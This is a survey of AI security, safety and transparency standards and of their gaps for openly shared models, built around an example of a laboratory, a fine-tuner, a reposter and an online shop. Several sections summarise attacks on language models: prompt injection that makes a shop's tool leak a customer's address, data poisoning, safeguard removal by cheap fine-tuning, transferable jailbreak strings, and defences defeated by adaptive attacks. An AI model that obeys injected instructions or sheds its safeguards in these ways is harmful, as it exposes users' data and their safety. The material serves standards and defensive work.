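# Standards for the security, safety and transparency of generative AI, and their gaps for openly shared models

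## What is being standardised, and what counts as a standard?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces content such as text, images and video. Standards bodies, government agencies and industry groups have written dozens of documents on how developers should build, secure, test and describe AI, and some of the newer ones explicitly cover generative models. Some are standards in the strict sense and others are guidelines, codes of practice or laws, although people often call them all standards.

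Such documents are easiest to apply when one company trains a model and runs it on its own servers. But the developers of many generative models publish the files, which other people then copy, alter and republish.

### Models, systems and hubs

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Building Trust*, a paper from the software company Red Hat (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), describes the product of training a large language model (a model that reads and writes text) as a file of billions of numbers, most commonly stored at 16 bits each. The developer ships this file with configuration files and other metadata, and a software library such as PyTorch loads it to run the model. A model is therefore mostly data with some code. Partly for this reason, the paper argues that the industry cannot simply apply its software security procedures to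 models.

An AI system is the larger product that people use, and the model is one part of it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data. Like ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard of 2022, it defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. In a chat service, the system includes the model, the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the guardrails (rules that limit the system's outputs and behaviour), any connected databases and the interface. Official definitions vary. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 presentation by the US National Institute of Standards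 and Technology (NIST), lists four of them and states that there is no perfectly crisp distinction.

Whether a flaw matters can depend on the system around the model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the example of a model that handles text and images and produces unsafe pictures for some prompts. If an application never uses the model to make pictures, the flaw is not a vulnerability in that application.

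An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Sidhpurwala and colleagues use the term "public model", which lets them avoid the dispute over what "open source" means for AI. People usually find these models on model hubs, such as Hugging Face, which host model files and their descriptions.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a chat model and publishes the weights on a hub with a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose, training, evaluation and limits. A second party, the fine-tuner, trains the model further on retail conversations, which changes the weights, and publishes the result. A third party, the reposter, quantises that version, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on smaller machines, and uploads it under its own account. An online shop then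 downloads the quantised copy and builds a customer service tool on it, with a system prompt, a filter and access to order records. Three different sets of weights now exist. Only the shop has built a system for customers, and it may never have had contact with the laboratory.

### Security, safety and transparency

AI security means protecting a model or system against attackers. AI safety means preventing harm to people and society from what a model does, whether or not anyone attacks it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues use a different term in each field for what can go wrong.

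They define a security *vulnerability* as a flaw in an AI system that results from an exploitable weakness and damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. Confidentiality fails when a model reveals information it should withhold, such as personal data. Integrity fails when an attacker corrupts the model, for instance by fine-tuning it to give wrong or specially crafted answers. Availability fails when an attacker stops the model from answering, though they treat most such cases as software problems. They also exclude the platform and libraries on which a model runs, because the software industry's scheme for numbering vulnerabilities already covers those.

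A safety *hazard* is "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Their examples are harmful content, biased decisions and breaches of social norms, and they propose a public numbering scheme for hazards modelled on the one for vulnerabilities. They say a vulnerability is present from the moment someone builds it into the software or model, even if it is discovered later, whereas a hazard may emerge years after release because expectations have shifted. An answer that offends one group also may not trouble another. Judging a hazard can therefore require ethicists, policymakers and the public as well as security engineers.

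A single prompt injection attack can reveal both a security vulnerability and a safety hazard. In this attack, someone places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. Suppose a customer of the online shop types a message that makes the tool ignore its system prompt, look up another customer's order and reply with that person's address and a string of abuse. The leaked address is a loss of confidentiality, so the shop has a security vulnerability. The abuse is outside the purpose of a customer service tool, so the shop also has a safety hazard. A security team that stopped the leak might leave the abusive behaviour in place, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend separate processes for security and safety under one risk management function.

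The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. The paper's category of loss of confidentiality includes output that could cause widespread damage if the information is not generally available, which many readers would regard as a safety matter. Its definition of a hazard also depends heavily on what the developer has declared. One of its sample scope statements reads "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." If the laboratory in the example published that statement, it could reject a report about the shop's abusive replies, leaving the shop to deal with the problem alone.

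Transparency means disclosing what a model is, how its developer made and tested it, and what it is unsuitable for. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model card to a food label or a safety data sheet. Their definition of a hazard depends on this disclosure, because nobody can show that a behaviour falls outside a model's intent and scope unless these are stated. They found that most of the bigger models had explicit cards, but practice among other models was uneven.

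### Standards, frameworks, codes and laws

Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of technical terms, defines a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use. This formal definition comes from a guide shared by the two main international standards organisations. Consensus does not require unanimity. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned.

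Standards bodies also publish documents that are not full standards. According to ISO, a technical specification covers work that is still developing or on which a full standard cannot be agreed immediately, while a technical report provides only information. Outside these bodies, an agency or company can issue a framework without putting it through a consensus process.

| Document | Who settles the text | Force on a company | Example |
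|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A committee by consensus, then a recognised body | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation |
| Technical specification | A standards body, at an earlier stage of agreement | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | ETSI TS 104 223, on AI security |
| Framework | The agency, company or group that issues it | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
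| Code of practice | Often a government or industry group, after consultation | Voluntary, unless a law or contract gives it effect | The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice |
| Law | A legislature | Binding on those it covers | The EU AI Act |

Material can move from one row to another. Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, describes one example from inside the UK government. British and American cybersecurity agencies first wrote guidelines for secure AI development. The UK's technology department based its code of practice on them, and ETSI then published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025. After consultation and a ballot through national standards organisations, ETSI adopted the specification as European Standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), this last step drew on the standards bodies of more than 30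 European countries.

National standards bodies must adopt European Standards. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. But a company can ignore the standard unless something else obliges it to comply. EU law can add weight through harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these give a presumption of conformity once the Commission has published their references in the EU's Official Journal.

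The reliable way to tell whether a document is a standard is to check who approved it and by what procedure. What a document is called is a poor guide. ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223 as "a robust framework", and ISO counts codes of practice among the forms that an International Standard can take. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, groups standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations under the heading "normative document".

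### The organisations that write them

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on information technology called JTC 1. Its subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, was set up in 2017. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes SC 42 as the focal point for AI standards in both organisations, which also guides other committees working on AI applications. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development in July 2026. NIST's March presentation includes an amendment on generative AI to the 2022 vocabulary standard among current projects.

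A sister subcommittee, SC 27, has written information security standards since 1990. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security in an organisation. SC 27 has 257 publications, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026). It works with SC 42 on security and privacy.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, share a committee on artificial intelligence called JTC 21. Its main task is to write the standards that will support the EU AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up those that are late. JTC 21's drafts in support of the Act include one on cybersecurity, although Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote that the Act's concept of high risk concerns only safety. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a separate body with its own technical committee on securing AI.

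NIST, a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidelines, coordinates the US government's part in AI standardisation and contributes to projects in SC 42 and SC 27. It is also piloting "zero drafts", texts that it prepares with public comment and then submits to a standards body at an advanced stage.

The remaining three bodies are industry and community groups. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes security guidance and tools, and one of its projects covers machine-readable lists of AI components. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, works on the security of open-source software, including tools for signing it. MLCommons is a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, including safety tests, and ISO lists it as a liaison organisation with access to SC 42's documents. Most of what these groups publish counts as a framework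 in the sense used here. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) says that private standards may be valid and relevant for their purpose but do not follow the disciplines of formal international standards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues counted more than ten bodies working on overlapping parts of AI security and safety, and saw the lack of consensus among them as an obstacle to workable regulation.

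### Requirements and certificates

The verb in each sentence of a standard determines how binding that sentence is. By convention, "shall" marks a requirement from which no deviation is permissible, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" gives permission (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015). ANSI, the American member of ISO, uses the three words in the same way in its guidance on ISO drafting. ETSI bars "must" from its documents except in direct quotation. For example, a standard for model publishers might provide that a publisher *shall* state the model's intended use, *should* sign its files and *may* publish its training code. A publisher could then claim to conform without signing its files, but not without stating the intended use.

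Some standards exist mainly to inform. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, records that SC 27's standard on security threats to AI systems was published on 14 October 2026. The standard's stated aim is to help organisations understand these threats and to describe how to detect and mitigate them.

Conformity assessment means checking whether someone or something meets a standard. The supplier, the customer or an independent party can do it. Certification is the assurance that an independent body gives after such a check. ISO does not certify anyone itself.

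What a certificate covers matters as much as who issued it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which sets out how an organisation arranges its work. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar European standard, EN 18286, as covering quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. An auditor who certifies the laboratory against ISO/IEC 42001 examines how it manages its AI work, whereas a product test examines a particular model or system, for example by running one version of the chat model on a fixed set of prompts and scoring its answers. The laboratory could hold a valid certificate and still release a model that fails such a test. The certificate also would not cover the copy that the shop downloaded, because two other parties changed the weights after the laboratory published them.

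Standards for checking organisations are further along than those for checking products. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, its requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, in 2025. Its guidance on conformity assessment schemes for AI systems and its series on testing AI were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. NIST says conformity assessment and test datasets need more scientific work or maturity before they are standardised.

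## What do management and risk frameworks require of a model developer?

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both published in 2023, cover how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST's framework offers no certification. Neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The developer decides what risk it will accept, records the decision and acts on it.

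### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), an identical national edition, sets out the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles as in other management system standards. A company that already manages information security under ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore extend its existing system to cover AI.

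To conform, the laboratory that publishes a chat model would first work out its role, because the requirements apply to developers, providers and customers to different extents. It would then set and document the boundary of its AI management system, which may cover only part of the organisation. For example, the laboratory could include its paid chat service but leave out the team that publishes open weights, and a customer who saw only the word "certified" would not know that the team was excluded.

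Top management must adopt an AI policy that commits the laboratory to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. It must also make someone responsible for ensuring that the system conforms and for reporting on its performance.

For the risk assessment, the standard requires the laboratory to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The laboratory might decide, for example, that the chat model may comply with no more than 1% of a fixed set of requests for dangerous instructions, since the standard sets no figure. For each risk, it estimates the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, the likelihood, then compares the result with its criteria. Its method must give consistent, valid and comparable results each time. For advice on method, the standard refers to ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document on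 AI risk management.

A separate impact assessment covers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. For an open-weight model, foreseeable misuse would plausibly include fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. The laboratory must document the findings and consider them in its risk assessment, but need not publish them. ISO/IEC (2025) later devoted a standard, ISO/IEC 42005, to this kind of assessment.

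The laboratory then chooses its controls, which are measures that limit or change a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups. The table shows six of them, with a guess at what each could mean for the laboratory.

| Subject of the group | One control | What the laboratory might do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal organisation | Set up a process for reporting concerns | Let staff object to a release, anonymously if they wish |
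| Impacts | Assess and document potential societal impacts | Write a study of likely misuse before publishing the weights |
| Life cycle | Define verification and validation measures, and criteria for using them | Choose test prompts and a pass mark |
| Data | Record the provenance of data | Log the origin of each training set |
| Information for others | Give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts | Publish an address to which the online shop can write |
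| Third parties | Allocate responsibilities among partners, suppliers, customers and others | State in the licence and model card what it leaves to fine-tuners |

The laboratory chooses the controls its risks call for, compares them with the 38 in Annex A to see whether it has missed any, and adds its own where the list falls short. It does not have to use all 38, but it must record its choices in a *statement of applicability* that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Annex B advises on how to carry out each control, and the laboratory can depart from that advice without explaining why. Finally, designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

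Once the system is running, the laboratory repeats its assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It also audits itself, choosing auditors for their objectivity, and top management reviews the results. If an audit finds that engineers released a version without running the required tests, the laboratory has to correct the failure, look for its cause, check whether it has happened elsewhere and review whether the fix worked.

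### Outside certification

A laboratory that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit this management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. The first audit has two stages, which check first that the organisation is ready and then that the system works in practice. The certificate then runs on a three-year cycle, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits.

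ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules for certifiers. According to ISO (2025), these are needed because auditors must have specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles matters such as data quality and transparency. The catalogue page for the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), refers to "a new certification market" that needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff.

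To keep certifiers independent, the final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) bars them from advising their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their clients' internal audits, even under another name. A certifier must hold insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. Its auditors need to know AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. One person may not have all of this knowledge, so the draft allows a certifier to assemble it in a team. An audit of the laboratory would need someone who understands language models, while an audit of a carmaker might need a specialist in image recognition. The published edition has sections on the same subjects, and on when a certifier should suspend, withdraw or narrow a certificate.

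A certificate is therefore evidence of a documented process, within a stated scope and at the time of the audit, and not of any model's test results. Speeki, a company that publishes guidance on the standard, warns that certification does not mean anyone has approved or validated each AI system. However, according to ISO/IEC (2025), a body that certifies AI products can take an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid duplicate tests. The product scheme would still need its own product criteria.

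### Can a firm certify weak practice?

Under the text of ISO/IEC 42001, two laboratories with very different safety criteria could hold the same certificate. For example, one might allow its chat model to comply with 1% of dangerous requests and the other 30%. The second could test every version against its limit, have its managers sign off the remaining risk, and review the arrangement every year. It could also leave out several Annex A controls and give its reasons in writing. The standard sets no maximum that would let an auditor judge 30% too high.

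The second laboratory still has to weigh consequences for society as well as for itself, account for foreseeable misuse and commit to meeting applicable legal requirements. An auditor could object if it ignored its own criterion or if its reasons for dropping a control did not follow from its risk assessment. These checks are more likely to detect carelessness than a deliberate decision to accept a high risk.

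One argument for process standards is that AI products vary too much for a single pass mark. The same standard has to cover a hospital's triage tool, a bank's fraud detector and a chat model, but in each organisation an auditor can check whether someone assessed the risks, approved the release and followed up failures. Agreed tests are also scarce, and NIST counts test datasets among the topics not yet ready for standardisation. A process also leaves records that a customer or a court could later ask to see, such as the 30% figure and a manager's approval of it.

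DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide from a certification body that sells such certificates, adds that a certificate has value because the certifier is independent of the organisation that built the system. Independence does not help much here, because an independent auditor would still have to measure the second laboratory against its own 30%.

The argument from variety is sound for a standard that covers all of AI, but it is weaker for chat models, which are similar enough that testers can give them the same prompts and compare the answers. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42119 series addresses the problem through testing, while EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, is another process standard. Until a common threshold exists, the value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends heavily on what the holder discloses with it. The standard requires the organisation to make its chosen controls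 available to interested parties only "as appropriate". A careful buyer would ask for the scope, the risk criteria and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

### NIST's four functions

Congress directed NIST to write its framework in a law of 2020, and the agency released it on 26 January 2023. NIST describes the drafting as consensus-driven, with public comments and workshops, but no standards body approved the result. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for voluntary use in any sector. It first names the qualities of a trustworthy AI system, among them that it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, and fair, with harmful bias managed. It then groups the work of managing risk into four functions:

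- **Govern** means building a culture of risk management, with policies and clear responsibilities. It applies across the whole organisation and at every stage.
- **Map** means establishing the context of a particular system and identifying its risks. The laboratory would record who is likely to download its chat model and for what.
- **Measure** means analysing those risks, for instance by testing how often the model invents facts.
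- **Manage** means ranking the risks and acting on them, which could include delaying the release.

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary. Each subcategory describes an outcome. One outcome under Manage is that an organisation regularly monitors the risks and benefits of third-party resources and documents the controls it applies to them.

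Much of NIST's framework overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, which cites it in a note on the roles of different organisations. NIST has also published tables that match its framework to other standards and frameworks. The main difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is that NIST's framework contains no "shall", the word ISO standards use to mark a requirement. A company can truthfully say it uses the framework after adopting only part of it, and no outside auditor decides whether it has done enough.

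### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST released its generative AI profile (AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

Several risks concern what a model produces. They include information that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and *confabulation*, which is false content stated confidently. Dangerous, violent or hateful content is one category, and obscene or degrading content is another. Harmful bias and *information integrity*, which covers the spread of false or misleading material, are also separate risks.

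Others concern data and rights, namely privacy, intellectual property and information security. *Human-AI configuration* covers problems in how people and systems work together, such as people relying too much on a model. The last two are environmental impacts and *value chain and component integration*, which covers the use of outside data, models or software that an organisation cannot trace or has not properly vetted.

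The profile suggests actions under the framework's subcategories. Each action has an identifier, made up of the function, the subcategory and a serial number, and is labelled with the risks it addresses. A developer can work through the tables function by function, or pick one risk and collect the actions labelled with it.

Value chain and component integration is the risk closest to the case of the laboratory, the fine-tuner, the reposter and the shop. Its actions under Govern include listing the outside parties with access to the organisation's content and keeping a register of approved suppliers. Its actions under Measure include assessing threats such as backdoors, compromised software dependencies and the exposure of model weights. Action MG-3.1-003, under Manage, is to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning and when an organisation uses a third party's model for a purpose the first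 tests did not cover. A further action is to review the model cards of third-party models.

The shop could use these actions as a checklist. It would read whatever model card came with the quantised copy, notice that someone had fine-tuned the model since the laboratory tested it, and run its own tests on customer service conversations. The actions suit the laboratory less well, because the profile treats exposure of the weights as a threat to assess, whereas the laboratory exposes them on purpose. Another limit, shared with ISO/IEC 42001, is that the profile suggests developers set minimum thresholds for approving a release but leaves the values to them.

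### Revision under a new US policy

NIST says on the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that version 1.0 "is being revised", and it lists the generative profile only in its 2024 form. According to the online summary, no version 2.0 had appeared by May 2026. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure such as power and water.

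Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", while existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the next day, has the new term in its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

The Action Plan's instruction concerns the framework and does not mention the profile. But the profile's entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts cover related topics, so NIST may have to change them too to keep the documents consistent. The revision could also increase the differences from ISO/IEC 42001, which requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

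### SC 42's projects on generative AI

None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 is specific to generative models. Two SC 42 projects address these models directly. One is the generative AI amendment to the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and the other is ISO/IEC 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI systems. Both were still in progress in March 2026, when NIST listed them among the projects it contributes to, but NIST did not say what stage either had reached. It also listed ISO/IEC 42003, which will give guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001.

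The amendment may take a while to affect certified organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its terms from the 2022 edition of the vocabulary, which it cites by date, and under the standard's own rule a dated reference covers only the cited edition. SC 42 would therefore probably have to update ISO/IEC 42001 before the new generative terms formally applied there.

ISO/IEC 25568 covers much the same subject as NIST's profile but is unfinished. For now, a developer will find more guidance on the risks specific to generative AI in the profile than in ISO/IEC 42001.

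### Evidence of use

Standards bodies have widely adopted ISO/IEC 42001. India adopted it unchanged in July 2024. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Information technology* describes the Slovenian edition of a European version, SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Adoption by a standards body makes a standard official in that country or region but does not show that companies follow it.

There is little evidence on how widely companies use these frameworks, and it comes mostly from interested parties. DQS writes that customers, regulators and supply-chain partners increasingly rely on third-party certification, but it gives no count of certificates. NIST points to examples of organisations that use its framework, and other groups have built on its work. In March 2026, for instance, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matched each item in the generative profile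 to its own catalogue of controls. These examples show that specialists know the documents, but not how many developers of generative models apply them or whether those that do release safer models.

### After the laboratory publishes the weights

To follow both documents, the laboratory would study misuse before release, test the chat model against its own criteria, record where the training data came from and have a manager accept the remaining risk. If it also followed NIST's profile, it would check that its tests covered each of the twelve risks. All of this work concerns one set of weights at one moment, while the laboratory still controls them.

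Several of ISO/IEC 42001's controls are written for a developer that still has access to the system after release. One calls for monitoring, repairs, updates and support while the system operates, and another calls for a plan to tell users about incidents. The laboratory can do both for its own chat service, but it cannot monitor a copy that runs on the shop's machines, and it may have no list of the people who downloaded the file. The standard is also harder to apply here because its controls concern AI systems, and the laboratory has published only a model.

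The later parties could take over the work. The standard's definition of an organisation includes sole traders, so even a fine-tuner working alone could run a small management system, though the standard does not oblige anyone to. If the shop chose to conform, it would have to control the outside products it relies on and check that its use of suppliers' products fits its own approach to responsible AI. But its immediate supplier is the reposter, an account on a model hub that may have made no commitments.

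## What do the security standards ask for across a model's life?

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework leave each organisation to identify its own risks. Security standards instead start from known attacks and list measures against them. Of these, ETSI EN 304 223 sets requirements that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while ISO/IEC 27090 and NIST's publications on AI security only give guidance.

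### The attacks and their names

NIST maintains a vocabulary of attacks on AI, known as AI 100-2, from which other documents borrow. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its latest final edition, treat predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI and give each type of attack an identifier. Their index lists prompt injection in a direct and an indirect form, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, distinguish by who writes the instructions. The main attacks are:

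- *Data poisoning*: an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples on which a model trains.
- *Model extraction*, or model theft: an attacker obtains information about a model's weights or architecture that its owner keeps secret.
- *Training data extraction*: an attacker recovers pieces of the data on which a generative model trained.
- *Evasion*: an attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it, such as a stop sign that a car's software takes for a speed limit sign.
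- *Direct prompt injection*: a user types instructions that override the developer's own.
- *Indirect prompt injection*: an attacker plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that the model will read later.

NIST's vocabulary covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data. NIST treats breaking into a server to copy the weights as an ordinary cybersecurity problem.

Some of the attacks need very little money or data. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of language models that companies offer as cloud services. In one study, researchers recovered a layer of weights from OpenAI's production models for less than $20. In another, researchers added five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions of documents, and about 90% of their attacks succeeded against models that looked up answers there.

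Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to send it queries. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model falls between the two, because they have the parameters but often not the data. They can prepare an attack on their own machine, where the developer cannot see it, and then try it on the online shop's customer service tool. The attack may also work on other companies' models. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that used open models to search for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. In the original experiments, the strings also worked on two closed models of the time, succeeding in 86.6% of attacks on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of attacks on GPT-4.

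NIST released a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model acts through tools such as a web browser, and has a separate index of attacks on them. It uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI".

### Thirteen principles over five stages

EN 304 223 applies to AI models and systems, including generative ones, but not to academics who build systems purely for research and will never deploy them. It assigns duties by role. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system, *System Operators* deploy or maintain one, and *Data Custodians* control the data it needs. The standard also defines End-users and Affected Entities, mostly as people whom the others should inform or protect. One organisation can have several roles.

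The definition of a Developer includes individuals and open-source models, so the laboratory and the fine-tuner in the running example are both Developers. The reposter probably is too, since quantising a model adapts it. The shop is a System Operator, and also a Developer because it built a system around the model. None of the five roles describes a model hub.

The standard has 72 numbered provisions under its thirteen principles. In the table, a provision that contains both "shall" and "should" counts as a "shall".

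| Stage | Principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
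| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only stage in which recommendations outnumber requirements. For example, System Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for signs of an attack is only recommended. The balance also varies within a stage. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, while four of the six on testing are recommendations.

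### What the provisions say

The exact verb matters most for the four subjects on which someone who downloads a model depends.

| Subject | A requirement | A recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Both Developers and System Operators "shall re-run evaluations" on any released model they plan to use | None |
| Documentation | Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" | Records of training data "should include at a minimum the source of the data" |
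| Testing | System Operators "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed" | Both roles "should use independent security testers" |
| End of life | Whoever retires a model "shall involve Data Custodians and securely delete applicable data" | None |

The supply chain provisions put most of the work on the party that chooses the model. If the shop picks a poorly documented or poorly secured model, it has to be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance by showing that there was no other supplier. It must also assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share its justification with End-users. If the reposter's quantised copy had no proper model card, a shop that used it would have to explain that decision to its customers. The shop also has to carry out due diligence on any outside provider it works with, and "should" make sure the provider follows the standard.

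Good evidence supports the rule that users must repeat evaluations. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The researchers also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples made the model less safe. A fine-tuner who used only retail conversations could therefore have unintentionally weakened the chat model's refusals, and the laboratory's published test results would not show it. However, the standard does not specify which evaluations to repeat or what result is good enough.

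Model files can also harm the computer that opens them. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, all of which ran code when loaded. EN 304 223 addresses this by requiring Developers and System Operators to follow secure software supply chain processes, but it does not list the checks.

ETSI requires Developers to keep an audit trail of the system's design and their plans for maintaining it, but only recommends that they share it with the System Operators and Data Custodians downstream. The recommended contents include what downstream users would most want to know, such as the sources of the training data, the intended scope, the guardrails and the likely ways of failing. A Developer could keep all of this to itself and still meet the requirement.

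The rule on hashes is firmer. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. If the laboratory publishes hashes, people who download its weights can confirm that their copy is exact. The shop cannot check its copy against the laboratory's hash, because fine-tuning and quantisation changed the file. It would need a hash from the reposter. Model signing is meant to identify who published a file, which a hash does not do.

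The standard requires developers who train on public data to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends recording the web address of each page and the date and time of collection. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker can poison large training sets by buying expired web domains that a dataset's index still lists. If a developer learned of such a purchase, it could use the recorded dates to check whether it had collected the page before or after the domain changed hands. According to the standard, people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all.

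Developers shall put every model they release through a security assessment. They "should" also share the findings with System Operators and check that a model's outputs do not let people work out secret details of the model or its training data.

### Two difficulties with the requirements

EN 304 223 sets no pass mark for any of these tests, and so has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001. One provision requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", a result nobody can guarantee. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can often provide, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice.

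These defences often fail when attackers adapt to them. Zhou and colleagues cite a team that tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection and defeated them all, with a success rate above 50% against each. Another team tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its own rules) and got past all of them. Its success rate was above 90% against most of them, although the developers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

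The standard partly recognises this where another provision says that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls. An assessor would probably have to judge whether the laboratory had made a reasonable effort. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to evaluate systems against the provisions.

The standard's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk particular to AI, but none of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection, direct or indirect. Its examples of attacks to include in threat modelling are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In *model inversion* an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, and in *membership inference* an attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. Prompt injection fits the standard's broad definition of an adversarial attack,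 so the general duty to withstand attacks covers it. However, a shop that worked through the provisions one at a time could still overlook prompt injection, which is the attack its customers are most likely to try.

The second difficulty is that several provisions, like some controls in ISO/IEC 42001, assume that the Developer keeps control of the model. ETSI concedes that some are "less applicable to AI systems involving open-source models" and refers readers to a guide, TR 104 128, but the standard does not identify which ones. They probably include the requirement to limit attacks through any API, the connection through which customers' software sends queries to a model, because a limit on the rate of queries has no effect on someone who runs the weights on their own computer. They probably also include the requirement to provide security patches "where possible" and notify System Operators,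 because the Developer may not know who those operators are.

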